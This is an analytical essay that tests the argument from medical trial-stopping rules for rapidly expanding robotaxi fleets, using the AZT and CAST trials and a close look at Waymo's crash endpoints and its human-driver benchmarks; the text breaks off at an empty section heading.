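# Medical Trial-Stopping Rules as a Test for Scaling Up Autonomous Systems

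## The argument from medical trials and what stopping early means

A trial-stopping rule is a condition, set before a medical trial begins, under which researchers end the trial early. Results build up while patients are still taking the treatment, and they can become so good or so bad that continuing would wrong the people who enrolled. In December 2025, the American neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin cited this idea as a reason to put many more driverless cars on the road quickly. Whether the reasoning applies to driverless cars depends on several steps that a well-run drug trial handles by design but that someone has to work out separately for a fleet of cars.

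The cars at issue are robotaxis, which are taxis that run with nobody at the wheel. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, has the fullest public record. Two newer operators are Tesla, whose robotaxis run in Texas, mainly in Austin, and Amazon's Zoox, which serves some districts of San Francisco and Las Vegas (Slotkin, *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, essay, July 2026). Many of the most alarming headlines are about cars with driver-assistance features, which are a separate category because they still need a human driver.

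### Slotkin's essay and the doctors' letter

Slotkin made his case in a guest essay in The New York Times, using Waymo's data on nearly 100 million "rider-only" miles, the company's term for miles with no human driver in the vehicle, with or without passengers. He reported that, compared with human drivers in the same places, Waymo's cars had 91% fewer crashes with serious injury or worse (those in which police record at least one person as incapacitated or killed) and 80% fewer crashes with any injury. In an interview that month, which NHPR carried as *Why one trauma doctor sees self-driving cars as a 'public health breakthrough'*, he said his first reaction to the data was that "this almost looks too good to be true."

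Slotkin wrote that researchers sometimes end a study early because of unexpected harm, and sometimes because a treatment works so well that "it would be unethical to continue giving anyone a placebo." He then argued for a "public health imperative to quickly expand the adoption of autonomous vehicles," citing the more than 39,000 Americans who had died in crashes the year before. Most of the difficulty lies in the step from the trial to the imperative, which he makes in about one sentence. The security writer Bruce Schneier reproduced the passage about trials in his post *AI vs. Human Drivers*, about a week after the essay came out.

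In May 2026 Slotkin and the cardiologist Eric Topol organized *An Open Letter from the Medical Community on America’s Road Deaths* on Doximity, a networking site for clinicians, with 18 other founding signatories. They cited a 2025 peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million driverless miles, which found 85% fewer crashes with serious injury or worse. They also cited a later Waymo release covering more than 170 million miles, which reported a 92% reduction. They wrote that when a medical intervention shows a benefit this large, doctors work to "change the standard of care."

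The signatories made two main requests. First, they wanted Congress and the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, to make every operator report its crashes per mile, where its cars drive, and how it compares with a validated benchmark, with independent auditors checking the figures against police reports, insurance claims and medical records. Second, they wanted states and cities to replace "unwarranted regulatory barriers" with rules that encourage deployment where the data supports it. They named New York, Massachusetts, Washington State, Minnesota and Washington, D.C. as places that had blocked the cars or were trying to. They also asked for planning for people who drive for a living. The two main requests are slightly in tension because, by the signatories' own account, Waymo is the only company that publishes what a clinician would need to judge the health effects. A rule of deploying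 where the data supports it could, for now, favor only Waymo's cars.

Slotkin is chief medical officer for strategy and growth at Geisinger, a Pennsylvania health system. Axios, in *Doctors rally behind autonomous vehicles as public health issue*, reported that he also co-founded Scrub Capital, a venture firm that invests in young healthcare companies. He told Axios that neither he nor Topol takes pay for the advocacy or has a financial interest in any autonomous-vehicle company. Schneier thought the original essay read as if Waymo had paid for it, but that is a remark about tone. Axios also reported that Waymo employees wrote the 2025 study, which is more useful to know when weighing the evidence. Their authorship is a reason to want the audits the letter calls for, though it doesn't show that the numbers are wrong.

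Slotkin has since written about his doubts. A month after the Times essay, he was riding in a Waymo when it stopped behind a construction dumpster and stayed there through a green light, and he wondered whether he had been "too certain." He kept his conclusion, and by July he was citing a larger Waymo release with a slightly better result.

### How a trial works and why it may stop early

In a randomized trial, researchers assign volunteers to groups by chance. One group gets the new treatment, and the control group gets either the existing treatment or a placebo, a dummy version with no active ingredient. Because the assignment is random, the groups should differ only by luck in age, severity of illness, and anything nobody thought to measure, so a later gap between them is evidence about the treatment. In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting which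 treatment. The researchers also choose an endpoint in advance, which is the outcome they will use to judge the treatment, with death being the clearest example.

An interim analysis is a look at a trial's accumulating results before its planned end. A separate group does it, because researchers who are treating patients should not see results that might change how they behave. *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), draft guidance from the US drug regulator, the FDA, describes a data monitoring committee as a group of experts, independent of the trial's sponsor, that reviews the data and recommends whether to continue, change or stop the trial. The committee usually recommends continuing, but the sponsor makes the decision.

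A committee may advise stopping a trial if it sees a credible increase in serious harm among people on the treatment, or strong evidence of benefit. It may also advise stopping for futility, when the trial has little chance left of showing a benefit and there is no point in exposing more people. The FDA usually considers it right to require less proof of harm than of benefit, and it wants a trial stopped for benefit only when the data are compelling and the risk of a false positive is low. Repeated looks at early, unstable results can easily show a benefit that isn't there, so the statistical plan has to include a stopping boundary, which is the strength of evidence a result must reach at an interim analysis before the trial may stop.

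Stopping a trial early loses information even when the decision is correct. FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), an international draft guideline, warns that a trial stopped early for benefit has fewer patients and shorter follow-up for judging safety, secondary outcomes and effects in particular kinds of patient. The guideline therefore expects early stopping mostly where the ethical reasons are compelling, as when the endpoint is survival. *Ethical issues in stopping randomized trials early because of apparent benefit* (Mueller, Montori and colleagues, 2007) goes further and makes an ethical case for continuing. Investigators feel bound to their current participants, but doctors will treat many later patients based on the result, and those patients have a claim to an accurate one. The paper recommends waiting for a large number of outcome events and then recruiting for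 a while longer to see whether the trend holds.

### The AZT trial of 1986

The best-known case of a trial stopped for benefit is probably that of azidothymidine, or AZT, the first drug that regulators approved for AIDS. The trial began in February 1986 and was due to end in December. Investigators enrolled 282 patients and randomly assigned 145 to AZT and 137 to a placebo. Some had AIDS and had recently survived a first bout of a particular pneumonia, while others had an advanced form of what doctors then called AIDS-related complex. According to Time's *A Ray of Hope in the Fight Against Aids*, the terms for stopping were set beforehand. Patients would come off the drug if it proved toxic, and the placebo patients would get it at once if it proved clearly beneficial. The company's project director did not expect the trial to stop early for benefit, saying it would take "one extraordinary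 effect to stop that trial."

*DCPC Board Ponders Screening Recommendations* (The Cancer Letter, 1986) describes how the AZT trial came to be stopped. The independent monitoring board first met on 1 August, voted to continue, and was due to meet again on 1 October. While preparing for that meeting, staff at the manufacturer, Burroughs Wellcome, noticed that one group had far fewer deaths, and they gave the board the data on 10 September. The board spent about a week checking for statistical artifacts and bias, then recommended that the placebo patients begin receiving AZT immediately. By then, 16 patients on placebo and one on AZT had died.

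If AZT had done nothing, each of those 17 deaths would have been about equally likely to fall in either group, and a split that lopsided in the drug's favor would turn up about once in 11,000 trials. This calculation doesn't adjust for how often anyone looked at the data, or for this look being unscheduled and prompted by the company. The FDA draft now recommends keeping sponsors away from running totals of this kind. When Fischl and colleagues published *The efficacy of azidothymidine (AZT) in the treatment of patients with AIDS* (1987), the tally had reached 19 deaths against one. Both tallies are still cited, but the board acted on the smaller one.

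When the trial stopped, the placebo patients were offered AZT, and both researchers and patients now knew who was taking it. *Progress in Drug Therapies for HIV Infection*, by Broder and Fauci, reports that an early-access program supplied the drug free to nearly 5,000 people outside the trial in 90 days. The Public Health Service announced the drug's license in *Approval of AZT* on 20 March 1987, six months after the trial stopped and following an FDA review of under four months. It described AZT as improving the "short-term survival" of certain patients. The approval did not cover other AIDS-associated conditions, and because supplies were short, the company at first restricted distribution to patients who fitted the label.

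That caution matched the evidence. Only 27 of the 282 patients had finished the planned 24 weeks, and Fischl and colleagues limited their claim to "a selected group of subjects" over 8 to 24 weeks. Richman and colleagues, in *The toxicity of azidothymidine (AZT) in the treatment of patients with AIDS* (1987), also reported serious reactions to the drug, particularly damage to the bone marrow, where the body makes blood cells. The trial had tested only one dose, so nobody knew whether patients needed that much. A later trial, with results in 1990, found that a lower dose worked at least as well with fewer side effects, according to *December 2, 1986* by the ACTG, the research network that ran it.

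Time has also reported a complaint that doctors in the trial had no standard way of treating patients' other illnesses, so it is nearly impossible to credit AZT with the result. That conclusion seems too strong. Uneven care complicates any trial, but random assignment spreads it across both groups. It would favor AZT only if doctors could tell who was on the drug and treated those patients differently. This is conceivable, since AZT visibly changed most patients' red blood cells within weeks, but the difference in care would have to explain a very large difference in deaths.

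The AZT record also helps assess a rival use of the same analogy. Alongside Slotkin's passage, Schneier quotes a co-author of *Driving Intelligence: The Green Book*, who finds it odd that testing of autonomous vehicles continues after so many deaths and injuries, when a drug trial with such a toll "would surely have been halted." This is wrong about drug trials. About 42% of the patients who started on AZT had died by 21 months, according to follow-up figures in *AZT and AIDS*, a review from the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, but the drug still counted as a success because patients without it died sooner. Stopping a trial for harm requires more deaths than in the control group. The co-author makes a better point in adding that a drug company cannot excuse itself from outside rules by saying that people would have died anyway. The FDA also recognizes that some reactions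 are so distinctive that a single case can show the drug caused them, without any comparison of rates.

### Three decisions that the analogy runs together

With AZT, different people made three decisions at different times, and each needed its own evidence.

The interests of the surviving placebo patients forced the monitoring board to decide whether to end the comparison. The researchers had put these patients on a dummy pill and could take them off it the same day. A robotaxi fleet has no such group. Nobody assigned some trips to Waymo and others to human drivers, and human driving will continue alongside the fleet for years whatever any committee concludes. The fleet can also add cars while data collection continues. The strongest moral argument in the medical case is that it is wrong to keep giving known people the worse treatment for the sake of the data, and that argument has no close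 equivalent on the road.

The FDA made the approval decision, which settled who could have AZT and for what. The analogy fits better here. A state that bars robotaxis resembles a regulator refusing a license, and the signatories of the Doximity letter make that point when they object that a person's risk of serious injury should not depend on "which side of a state line they drive on." But a license has limits, and the one for AZT covered the patients in whom it had worked. The equivalent for a robotaxi company would be permission to run a particular system on particular kinds of road. A regulator can withdraw that permission, as California did when it suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a General Motors company, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023.

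The next question was whether to expand use to people unlike those in the trial. If AZT kept very sick patients alive, it was reasonable to hope that it would do more for people who had the virus but felt well. *Zidovudine in asymptomatic human immunodeficiency virus infection* (1990) reports one trial of this idea, using AZT's other name. The official release, *Results of Controlled Clinical Trials of Zidovudine in Early HIV Infection*, records that a monitoring board reviewed the trial's data in August 1989. According to the figures in *AZT and AIDS*, the early results were excellent. After an average of 13 months, 33 of 428 people on placebo had developed AIDS or died, compared with 11 of 453 on the lower dose. After 31 months, the counts were 78 of 493 on placebo and 79 of 542 on the lower dose, or roughly 16% and 15%.

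Part of that fading may come from the unblinding in 1989, when the placebo group was also offered the drug. The results of a European trial called Concorde are harder to explain away. It compared starting AZT at once with waiting, in 1,749 people without symptoms. The immediate group did better in the first year, but after three years 176 of 877 had developed AIDS or died, against 171 of 872 among those who waited. The earlier result in very sick patients still stood, but it didn't show whether the drug would help healthier ones.

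Slotkin's conclusion concerns this last decision, because he wants adoption to expand quickly, with more cars in more cities and on more kinds of road, perhaps from more companies. But his comparison is with the first decision, whether to end a trial. Broder and Fauci also credit the controlled trial for AZT's speed. The drug reached pharmacies about two years after its effect showed up in a test tube, when seven to ten years was usual, and they thought doctors would very likely have dismissed it altogether without the placebo group.

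### The argument as a set of premises

Slotkin's reasoning is compressed, and he might well prefer to phrase parts of it differently. To get from Waymo's record to rapid expansion, though, it seems to need all of the following:

1. Crashes with serious injury or worse, together with crashes that injure anyone, are the right endpoint for judging driverless cars.
2. The human benchmark, an estimate of the crash rate of human drivers in the places where the fleet operates, shows what would have happened if people had driven the same miles.
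3. The gap between the fleet and the benchmark is too wide to be chance, even though Waymo keeps publishing new totals and advocates can pick their moment to cite them.
4. The true benefit is close to the reported one.
5. No harm that is too rare to have shown up yet, such as a software fault that strikes many cars at once, is large enough to cancel the benefit.
6. The benefit will carry over to the software versions, cities, road types and operators that expansion would add.
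7. Waiting for better evidence would cost more lives than rapid expansion would put at risk.

Therefore, governments should let robotaxi fleets expand quickly.

People who make the argument tend to state the second premise as fact. Defant (2026) writes in *Driverless Cars and Human Error* that "the human driver is the control group." Human drivers are not strictly a control group, because who drove where was not decided at random, and how well an estimated benchmark can substitute for one is an open question. The sixth premise appears in the Doximity letter only as a condition: "If these results hold as deployment scales." A similar condition failed for symptom-free patients on AZT.

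The trial analogy is supposed to supply the seventh premise. That premise was easy to accept in September 1986, when waiting until December meant leaving identifiable patients on a placebo. For robotaxis, whether it holds depends on how fast the service would expand and what anyone would learn by expanding more slowly. Someone could reject it, or doubt the premises about rare harm and carry-over, and still think Waymo's existing cars should keep running where they are.

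## Choosing the outcome to judge by

Slotkin's argument depends on injury crashes being the right endpoint for a driverless car. Medical practice gives some reason to check this premise, even though it looks like the easiest one to accept. Researchers fix a trial's endpoint in advance because a treatment can affect many things, and someone who chooses afterwards can pick whatever happened to improve. If they tested a useless drug on ten unrelated outcomes, each with the usual 5% risk of a false positive, they would have about a 40% chance of finding at least one apparent benefit.

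Robotaxi companies also have many outcomes to choose from, and no protocol requires them to stick to one. Waymo has published its crash comparisons on its Safety Impact Data Hub since September 2024, and the hub's release notes list the changes to them (Waymo, 2025). In October 2024 the company widened its definition of an injury crash to include injuries of unknown severity, which raised its own count slightly. In June 2025 it removed police-reported crashes from the main page because police in California under-record crashes that damage only property. That September it said it would stop comparing crashes with any property damage because a change in federal reporting rules had left no comparable figures for human drivers.

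These explanations are reasonable, and the wider injury definition worked against the company. But Waymo's advantage is smaller for police-reported crashes than for the outcomes still on the page, so visitors now see only the larger reductions unless they download the police-reported results.

Two kinds of endpoint need particular care. A surrogate endpoint stands in for the outcome people care about, usually because it is quicker or easier to observe, as when researchers measure blood pressure instead of waiting for strokes. It fails if the treatment changes the surrogate but not the outcome. A composite endpoint counts several outcomes as one, such as "heart attack or death." This gives a faster answer because there are more events to count, but if the mildest outcome is also the most common, the total will mostly reflect that one. In Waymo's list, airbag deployment is a surrogate for harm,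 and "serious injury or worse" is a composite of serious injuries and deaths.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Many people who survive a heart attack have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart. Doctors in the 1980s knew that frequent extra beats were associated with a death rate about four times higher. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the beats very well, and regulators had approved both for serious rhythm disorders. Doctors increasingly gave them to heart-attack survivors with few or no symptoms, expecting that fewer extra beats would mean fewer sudden deaths. Earlier trials of rhythm drugs had not shown this benefit (DeMets and Friedman, *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*). By April 1989, the manufacturers estimated, more than 200,000 Americans were taking one of the two drugs (Maloney, 1989,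 *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*).

The trial, known as CAST, began enrolling patients in June 1987 to find out whether suppressing the beats saved lives. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute funded it. The primary endpoint was death from a disturbed heart rhythm, and the investigators planned to enroll 4,400 patients, enough to detect a 30% reduction. Each patient first tried one or more of three drugs (these two and moricizine). Only those whose extra beats fell by at least 80% entered the main comparison, in which the investigators randomly assigned them to the drug that had worked or to a placebo. So everyone in that comparison had already improved on the surrogate.

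The investigators designed the trial to look only for benefit. Before enrollment started, the data monitoring committee tightened the standard for showing benefit and added a matching boundary for harm. It called the harm boundary "advisory" so that it would not have to wait for the results to cross it. DeMets and Friedman write that nobody on the committee expected the boundary to matter.

The committee first saw results in September 1988, with the groups labeled only X and Y. There had been 3 sudden deaths among 576 patients in one group and 19 among 571 in the other. These 22 deaths were about 5% of the number the trial expected, and the committee decided to stay blinded and meet again in six months. The 19 deaths were in the group on active drugs, and the split would have crossed the harm boundary if anyone had applied it. But the count was incomplete. A full search of the clinics would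 have found 10 deaths on placebo and 22 on the drugs by that date, and that split would not have crossed the boundary.

By late January 1989 the gap had widened, and staff at the trial's coordinating center alerted the sponsor. The committee learned which group was which on a conference call on 2 March. It asked staff to verify the treatment codes and search the clinics for unreported deaths, then met on 16 and 17 April to review the data. According to the *Preliminary report* (1989), 56 of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo, a death rate about 2.5 times as high. Rhythm disturbances caused 33 deaths and nonfatal cardiac arrests in the drug group and 9 in the placebo group. The committee recommended dropping both drugs when about 15% of the expected events had occurred.

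The institute and the regulators informed the public quickly because so many people outside the trial were taking the drugs. Maloney describes frightened patients calling doctors who knew only what they had read in the newspapers.

Moricizine stayed in the trial because few patients had taken it and early results slightly favored it. The investigators redesigned the study to compare it with a placebo from the first dose. By July 1991, 15 patients had died suddenly during their first two weeks on moricizine, compared with 3 on placebo, and the committee ended that part of the trial as well.

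The extra beats did predict death, and the drugs did suppress them. The mistake was to assume that suppressing the beats would prevent deaths. Encainide and flecainide would have succeeded in a trial that used extra beats as its endpoint. However, CAST tested a particular group of patients, and a 2026 review, *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, argues that doctors later extended its findings too far, to people with quite different heart conditions.

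Minor crashes could mislead in a similar way. Among human drivers, places and habits that produce many small collisions may well produce more deaths too, but that relationship comes from human errors. In *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026), Henry Liu, who leads a transportation research center at the University of Michigan, says that about 95% of autonomous vehicles' accidents and disengagements happen in situations that people find routine. If autonomous vehicles' mistakes are that different, their minor crashes may be a poor guide to their fatal ones. Measuring serious harm directly is safer wherever there are enough miles to do so.

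### From any contact to death

The driving outcomes to choose from range from a scraped bumper to a death. The more serious ones are rarer and generally better recorded.

**Any contact.** Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving their automated vehicles, and until June 2025 this included crashes with any amount of damage. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, reviewed the reports for 2021 to 2024. They judged 78% of 736 crashes on public roads to be milder than anything a reasonable person would report to the police. Their sample includes 372 driverless Waymo crashes over about 50 million miles, or roughly 7 per million miles. There is no comparable record for human drivers. Waymo cites a federal estimate that 60% of human crashes with only property damage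 go unreported, and elsewhere on the same page puts the figure at 69.7%. Many of the contacts are also very minor. In 41% of the collisions Waymo has reported between vehicles or with fixed objects, no vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph.

**Police-reportable crashes.** Human drivers had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles on ordinary streets in the areas that Teoh and colleagues studied. Waymo's driverless cars had 1.28 that were definitely or possibly reportable, which is 68% fewer. This outcome measures real collisions, but it counts minor damage and deaths alike. It also requires a judgment about which robotaxi crashes a human driver would have reported. The three researchers made that judgment from written accounts, and their ratings were fairly consistent with the federal reports, which noted police involvement in 16% of the crashes they rated unreportable and 68%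 of those they rated reportable.

The written accounts are a weak point because the companies write them. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, had a language model apply a similar test to a larger set of reports. The model rated 46% of the crashes with a named police agency as unreportable because the accounts never mentioned the police. Towing can also be a misleading sign of severity, even though it looks more objective. Operators collect any car that cannot resume driving itself, even one with little damage, and Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle needed a tow, compared with 159 in which the other party's did.

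Crashes that cause any injury are still common enough to give an answer fairly soon, since the human benchmark is 3.77 per million miles. This outcome also measures actual harm, although the harm can range from a sore neck to a death. Waymo counts any injury that someone alleges, but police never hear about roughly a third of human injury crashes. Waymo therefore scales the human figure up, and the result depends partly on that adjustment.

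**Airbag deployment.** In the human benchmark, an airbag deploys in 1.61 crashes per million miles. Deployment leaves little doubt about whether someone was hurt, so it is a useful check on injury counts. But it is a better measure of a collision's force than of what happened to the people in it, and a car can badly injure a pedestrian without setting off an airbag. Nobody has a good estimate of how many airbag crashes go unreported among human drivers, so Waymo does not adjust for underreporting.

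The human benchmark for **serious injury or worse** is 0.21 crashes per million miles, or about one in every 5 million. Among outcomes that happen often enough to count, this one is closest to what a trauma surgeon cares about. It depends on the code a police officer enters for the most seriously injured person, which is a rougher judgment than a hospital diagnosis. Waymo requests the police report for each possible case and records the crash's status as unknown if it cannot get the report before publication.

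**Death** matters most and is the hardest outcome to miss, but it is very rare. In Teoh and colleagues' data, human drivers were involved in about one fatal crash per 45 million miles, and Waymo has not yet driven enough miles for a reliable comparison.

Of these outcomes, serious injury or worse seems the best primary endpoint for a regulator judging a fleet of Waymo's size. Injury crashes and airbag crashes could serve as secondary endpoints, since they are common enough for the regulator to check whether a striking result rests on a handful of cases.

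### Waymo's results through June 2026

Waymo reports 271.3 million rider-only miles through June 2026. Its comparison with human drivers covers surface streets and includes every qualifying crash, regardless of fault. The human benchmark comes from local police records, which Waymo weights toward the areas where it drives most.

| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human benchmark, crashes per million miles | Difference |
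|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in the Waymo vehicle | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% fewer |
| Serious injury or worse | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The percentages rest on very different amounts of evidence. Waymo reports 841 fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, which implies about 180 crashes instead of just over 1,000. For serious injury or worse, it reports 55 fewer, which implies about 3 crashes instead of 58. If three crashes of unknown status were later found to qualify as serious, the reduction would fall from 95% to about 90%. That would still be a very large benefit, but with so few serious crashes, a change of two or three points between Waymo releases means little.

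The overall figure also combines very different results for different types of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 the benchmark predicts, a reduction of 96%. Crashes that injured pedestrians were down 93%, with 7 instead of 93, and those that injured cyclists were down 86%. Rear-end crashes with injuries were down only 48%, with 88 instead of 169. They make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of those the benchmark predicts.

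In most of these rear-end crashes, someone else probably hit the Waymo. Through 2024, Teoh and colleagues found 2 police-reportable crashes in which a driverless Waymo ran into the vehicle ahead and 13 in which another vehicle ran into the Waymo. Waymo's rate of rear-ending others was 91% below the human rate. Its rate of being rear-ended was 40% below the human rate, but with so few crashes that difference could be due to chance.

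A car that brakes abruptly can cause a collision without being legally to blame, so these crashes should not be dismissed as other people's fault. Jang found no sign of this problem in one rough check. Automated cars were stationary in 52% of the rear-end crashes Jang examined, compared with 65% for human-driven cars. If automated cars had a habit of stopping unexpectedly, their share might have been higher than the human one. Waymo is still right to count crashes regardless of fault, because a passenger can suffer a neck injury whoever is to blame.

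The pattern is mostly reassuring about severity. Teoh and colleagues rated only 20% of automated vehicles' front-to-rear crashes as police-reportable, but 72% of those in which one vehicle hit the side of another, as often happens at intersections. Waymo's largest gains are therefore in a more severe kind of crash. Head-on crashes are an exception. They were the most likely to be police-reportable, and Waymo had 9 with an airbag deployment, compared with 13 expected from the benchmark, a difference that could be due to chance.

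Jang offers some support by comparing the mix of crash types in the federal reports with the mix in a national sample of human crashes, which requires no mileage figures. The share of crashes that involved a turn across another vehicle's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. This fits with Waymo's low number of intersection crashes, but it can't show that driverless cars crash less often, and it depends on how a language model classified the crash accounts.

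### Pooled deaths, empty cars and hazards without crashes

Zipper, a transportation journalist, objects that Waymo "lumps fatalities together with serious injuries," although serious injuries are more likely to be missing from the data. At the human rates above, only about one in ten crashes in the combined category would be fatal, so the category mostly measures serious injury. The death rate might not follow the serious-injury rate. Liu suggested to Zipper that robotaxi crashes might be deadlier than similar crashes in ordinary cars because passengers may not wear seat belts. There is a little evidence that some don't. In Teoh and colleagues' sample, 5 of the 33 Waymos with people inside had at least one person unbelted.

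Waymo replies that leaving deaths out would be worse, because a technology that turned serious injuries into deaths would then look like an improvement. That is a good reason to include deaths in the total, but it doesn't explain why the hub doesn't also report them separately. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to calculate a meaningful death rate and intends to add one later. Publishing the count alone in the meantime would do little harm, provided readers understood how little they could conclude from it. The CAST committee had data on both deaths from heart-rhythm problems and deaths from any cause, and its decision was easier because both supported the same conclusion.

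Another complaint is that many robotaxis are empty. Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, told Zipper that about half of Waymo's California mileage is without passengers. A robotaxi that is empty half the time averages 0.5 occupants, while an ordinary taxi averages 1.5 because it always has a driver and has a passenger half the time. Koopman would therefore expect robotaxis to do only a third as much harm to their occupants as ordinary taxis.

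The effect appears in crash records. Of the 64 driverless Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues rated definitely or possibly police-reportable, 31 involved an empty Waymo. Of those 31, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% of crashes with an occupied Waymo. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes across all companies involved an empty vehicle. In a subset of 167 crashes, someone was hurt in 14% of those with an empty vehicle and 44% of those with an occupied one, compared with 66% for human drivers. Jang calculates that empty vehicles account for about 42% of the difference between driverless vehicles and human drivers in the share of crashes that injure someone.

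The 42% describes only how harmful a crash is once it has happened, and Waymo's cars also crash less often. Jang's figures can be used to correct for empty cars. Someone was hurt in 28% of all the driverless crashes in the subset. If crashes of empty cars had been as likely to injure someone as crashes of occupied ones, injury crashes would have been about 1.6 times as common. Multiplying Waymo's injury rate by 1.6 gives about 1.0 per million miles, which is 72% below the human benchmark instead of 82%. The correction is crude, since trips with passengers may differ in route, time of day and speed, but it suggests that empty cars account for only part of the measured benefit.

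Waymo replies that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car. Airbag crashes are down 82%, the same as injury crashes, so the cars must be having fewer violent collisions, rather than just having them while empty. Waymo also counts injuries to pedestrians, cyclists and people in other vehicles, whom an empty Waymo can still hurt. These points answer the objection fairly well.

Whether an empty mile should count as a mile remains open. Teoh and colleagues accept that having fewer people at risk may be a real public benefit, but note that extra robotaxi traffic could reduce or reverse it. To measure the risk of transporting people, one could divide Waymo's crashes by its miles with passengers. If half its miles everywhere were empty, it would have about 1.3 injury crashes per million passenger-carrying miles, still about 64% below the benchmark.

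The hardest objection to answer concerns dangerous behavior that has not yet led to a crash. Zipper lists robotaxis that drove into floodwater, passed through an active police scene, and froze at San Francisco intersections when a power cut turned off the traffic lights in December 2025. That month Waymo also issued a recall because its cars had been driving past stopped school buses. *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries*, a 2026 news report, says that a Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. Federal crash rules rarely require companies to report such events, so Waymo's statistics leave them out.

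Waymo's crash totals include crashes in which another vehicle hits a Waymo that has stopped in the road, but not the death of a patient whose ambulance was delayed by a Waymo. A car that passes a hundred stopped school buses without hitting a child also adds nothing to any outcome in the table.

Drug trials track side effects separately from the endpoint. CAST's investigators planned to watch for worsening heart failure and new rhythm problems as well as deaths. A regulator could require companies to report how often, per mile, their cars pass stopped school buses, obstruct emergency vehicles or become stranded in traffic. Human drivers do these things too, so the counts would mean little without human rates for comparison. The counts would also be surrogates, which may not track serious harm. In CAST, nonfatal complications were about equally common on the drugs and on placebo, even though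 more patients died on the drugs. A clean record on these hazards would therefore not prove that the cars were safe. But a repeated fault around school buses needs fixing before a child is hurt, even if the crash rate is low.

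## Building a comparison without a control group

A regulator who has chosen an outcome still needs to know how often it would have happened if people had driven the same miles. In the AZT trial, the placebo group supplied the equivalent figure, the death rate without the drug. Random assignment meant that the two groups differed only by chance, apart from the drug. Statisticians could therefore treat the gap in deaths as the drug's effect plus chance, and calculate how much chance was likely to contribute.

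Nobody assigns trips to robotaxis at random. Waymo's cars differ from surrounding traffic in where and when they drive, on which kinds of street, and in how new they are. The records differ too, because companies must report bumps that most drivers would never report. An analyst has to notice each difference, find data on it and adjust for it. Any difference the analyst misses can bias the estimate, and more miles will make that estimate more precise without removing the bias.

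The large gap makes the comparison more credible. Waymo has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles and its human benchmark is 3.77, so the benchmark would have to be more than five times too high for the advantage to disappear. An unmeasured difference in driving hours could easily account for a 10% reduction, but accounting for an 82% reduction would take a much larger error, or several in the same direction.

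### How Waymo builds its human benchmark

Waymo calculates its benchmark for human drivers from state data, dividing the crashes that police record by the estimated miles driven. It counts only passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates. It leaves out freeways because its cars have driven too few freeway miles for a separate comparison. The exclusion matters because 22% of the crashes that police recorded for human drivers in the areas Teoh and colleagues studied for IIHS happened on interstates and freeways.

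The human and robotaxi crash rates must also use the same unit. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then collide with each other. Together they have had one crash in 200 miles, but each of them crashed after 100. A robotaxi that collides with someone after 100 miles has the same record as either driver, yet comparing it with the rate of one crash per 200 miles would make it seem to crash twice as often. Waymo therefore counts crashed vehicles for both humans and robotaxis. For the whole United States in 2022, this raises the human rate from 1.9 crashes to 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. This large increase favors Waymo, but it comes from matching the units correctly.

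The correction for unreported injuries is easier to dispute. A federal study estimated that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes, so the correction divides the recorded rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Some correction is fair, because Waymo's count includes any injury that anyone alleges. But the 32% is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that underreporting may vary between cities and that it can't easily put a margin of error on the figure. Without the correction, Waymo's advantage in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't apply this correction to airbag crashes or serious injuries.

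Ride-hailing trips also cluster in dense districts, where all drivers crash more often. To allow for this, Waymo divides each city into cells of about half a square mile and weights the human crash rate in each cell by the share of its own miles driven there. If a fleet did 80% of its driving in a downtown cell with 5 crashes per million miles and 20% in a suburban cell with 1, its benchmark would be 4.2 crashes per million miles. Waymo (2025) reports that introducing this method in October 2024 raised the injury benchmark from 2.97 to 3.84, or 29%, and the airbag benchmark by 18%.

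Waymo has a sound reason for the reweighting, although it is fair to be wary when a company introduces an adjustment that improves its own results. It publishes the data for each cell so that outsiders can repeat the calculation. Its conclusion also doesn't depend on the reweighting. If the reweighting still has about the effect it had in 2024, Waymo would have roughly 66% fewer injury crashes than human drivers without either it or the correction for unreported injuries.

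Several differences remain. Crash rates are higher late at night, but the state mileage figures are annual averages, so Waymo can't adjust for the time of day. In Teoh and colleagues' sample, 41% of Waymo's police-reportable crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human crashes. If that means Waymo does more of its driving at night, the benchmark is too low and understates its advantage. Speed may bias the comparison in Waymo's favor, because a fleet that keeps to slow streets should seriously injure fewer people whoever is driving. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human crashes, although the limit was missing for about a quarter of the human ones.

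The dates don't match either, because Waymo's data files compared its newest driving with a 2022 benchmark for human drivers at least through the September 2025 release. Medical researchers call this a historical control, and they distrust it because other things change in the meantime. If human driving has become safer since 2022, the benchmark crash rate is now too high.

### The RAVE checklist and the Standing General Order

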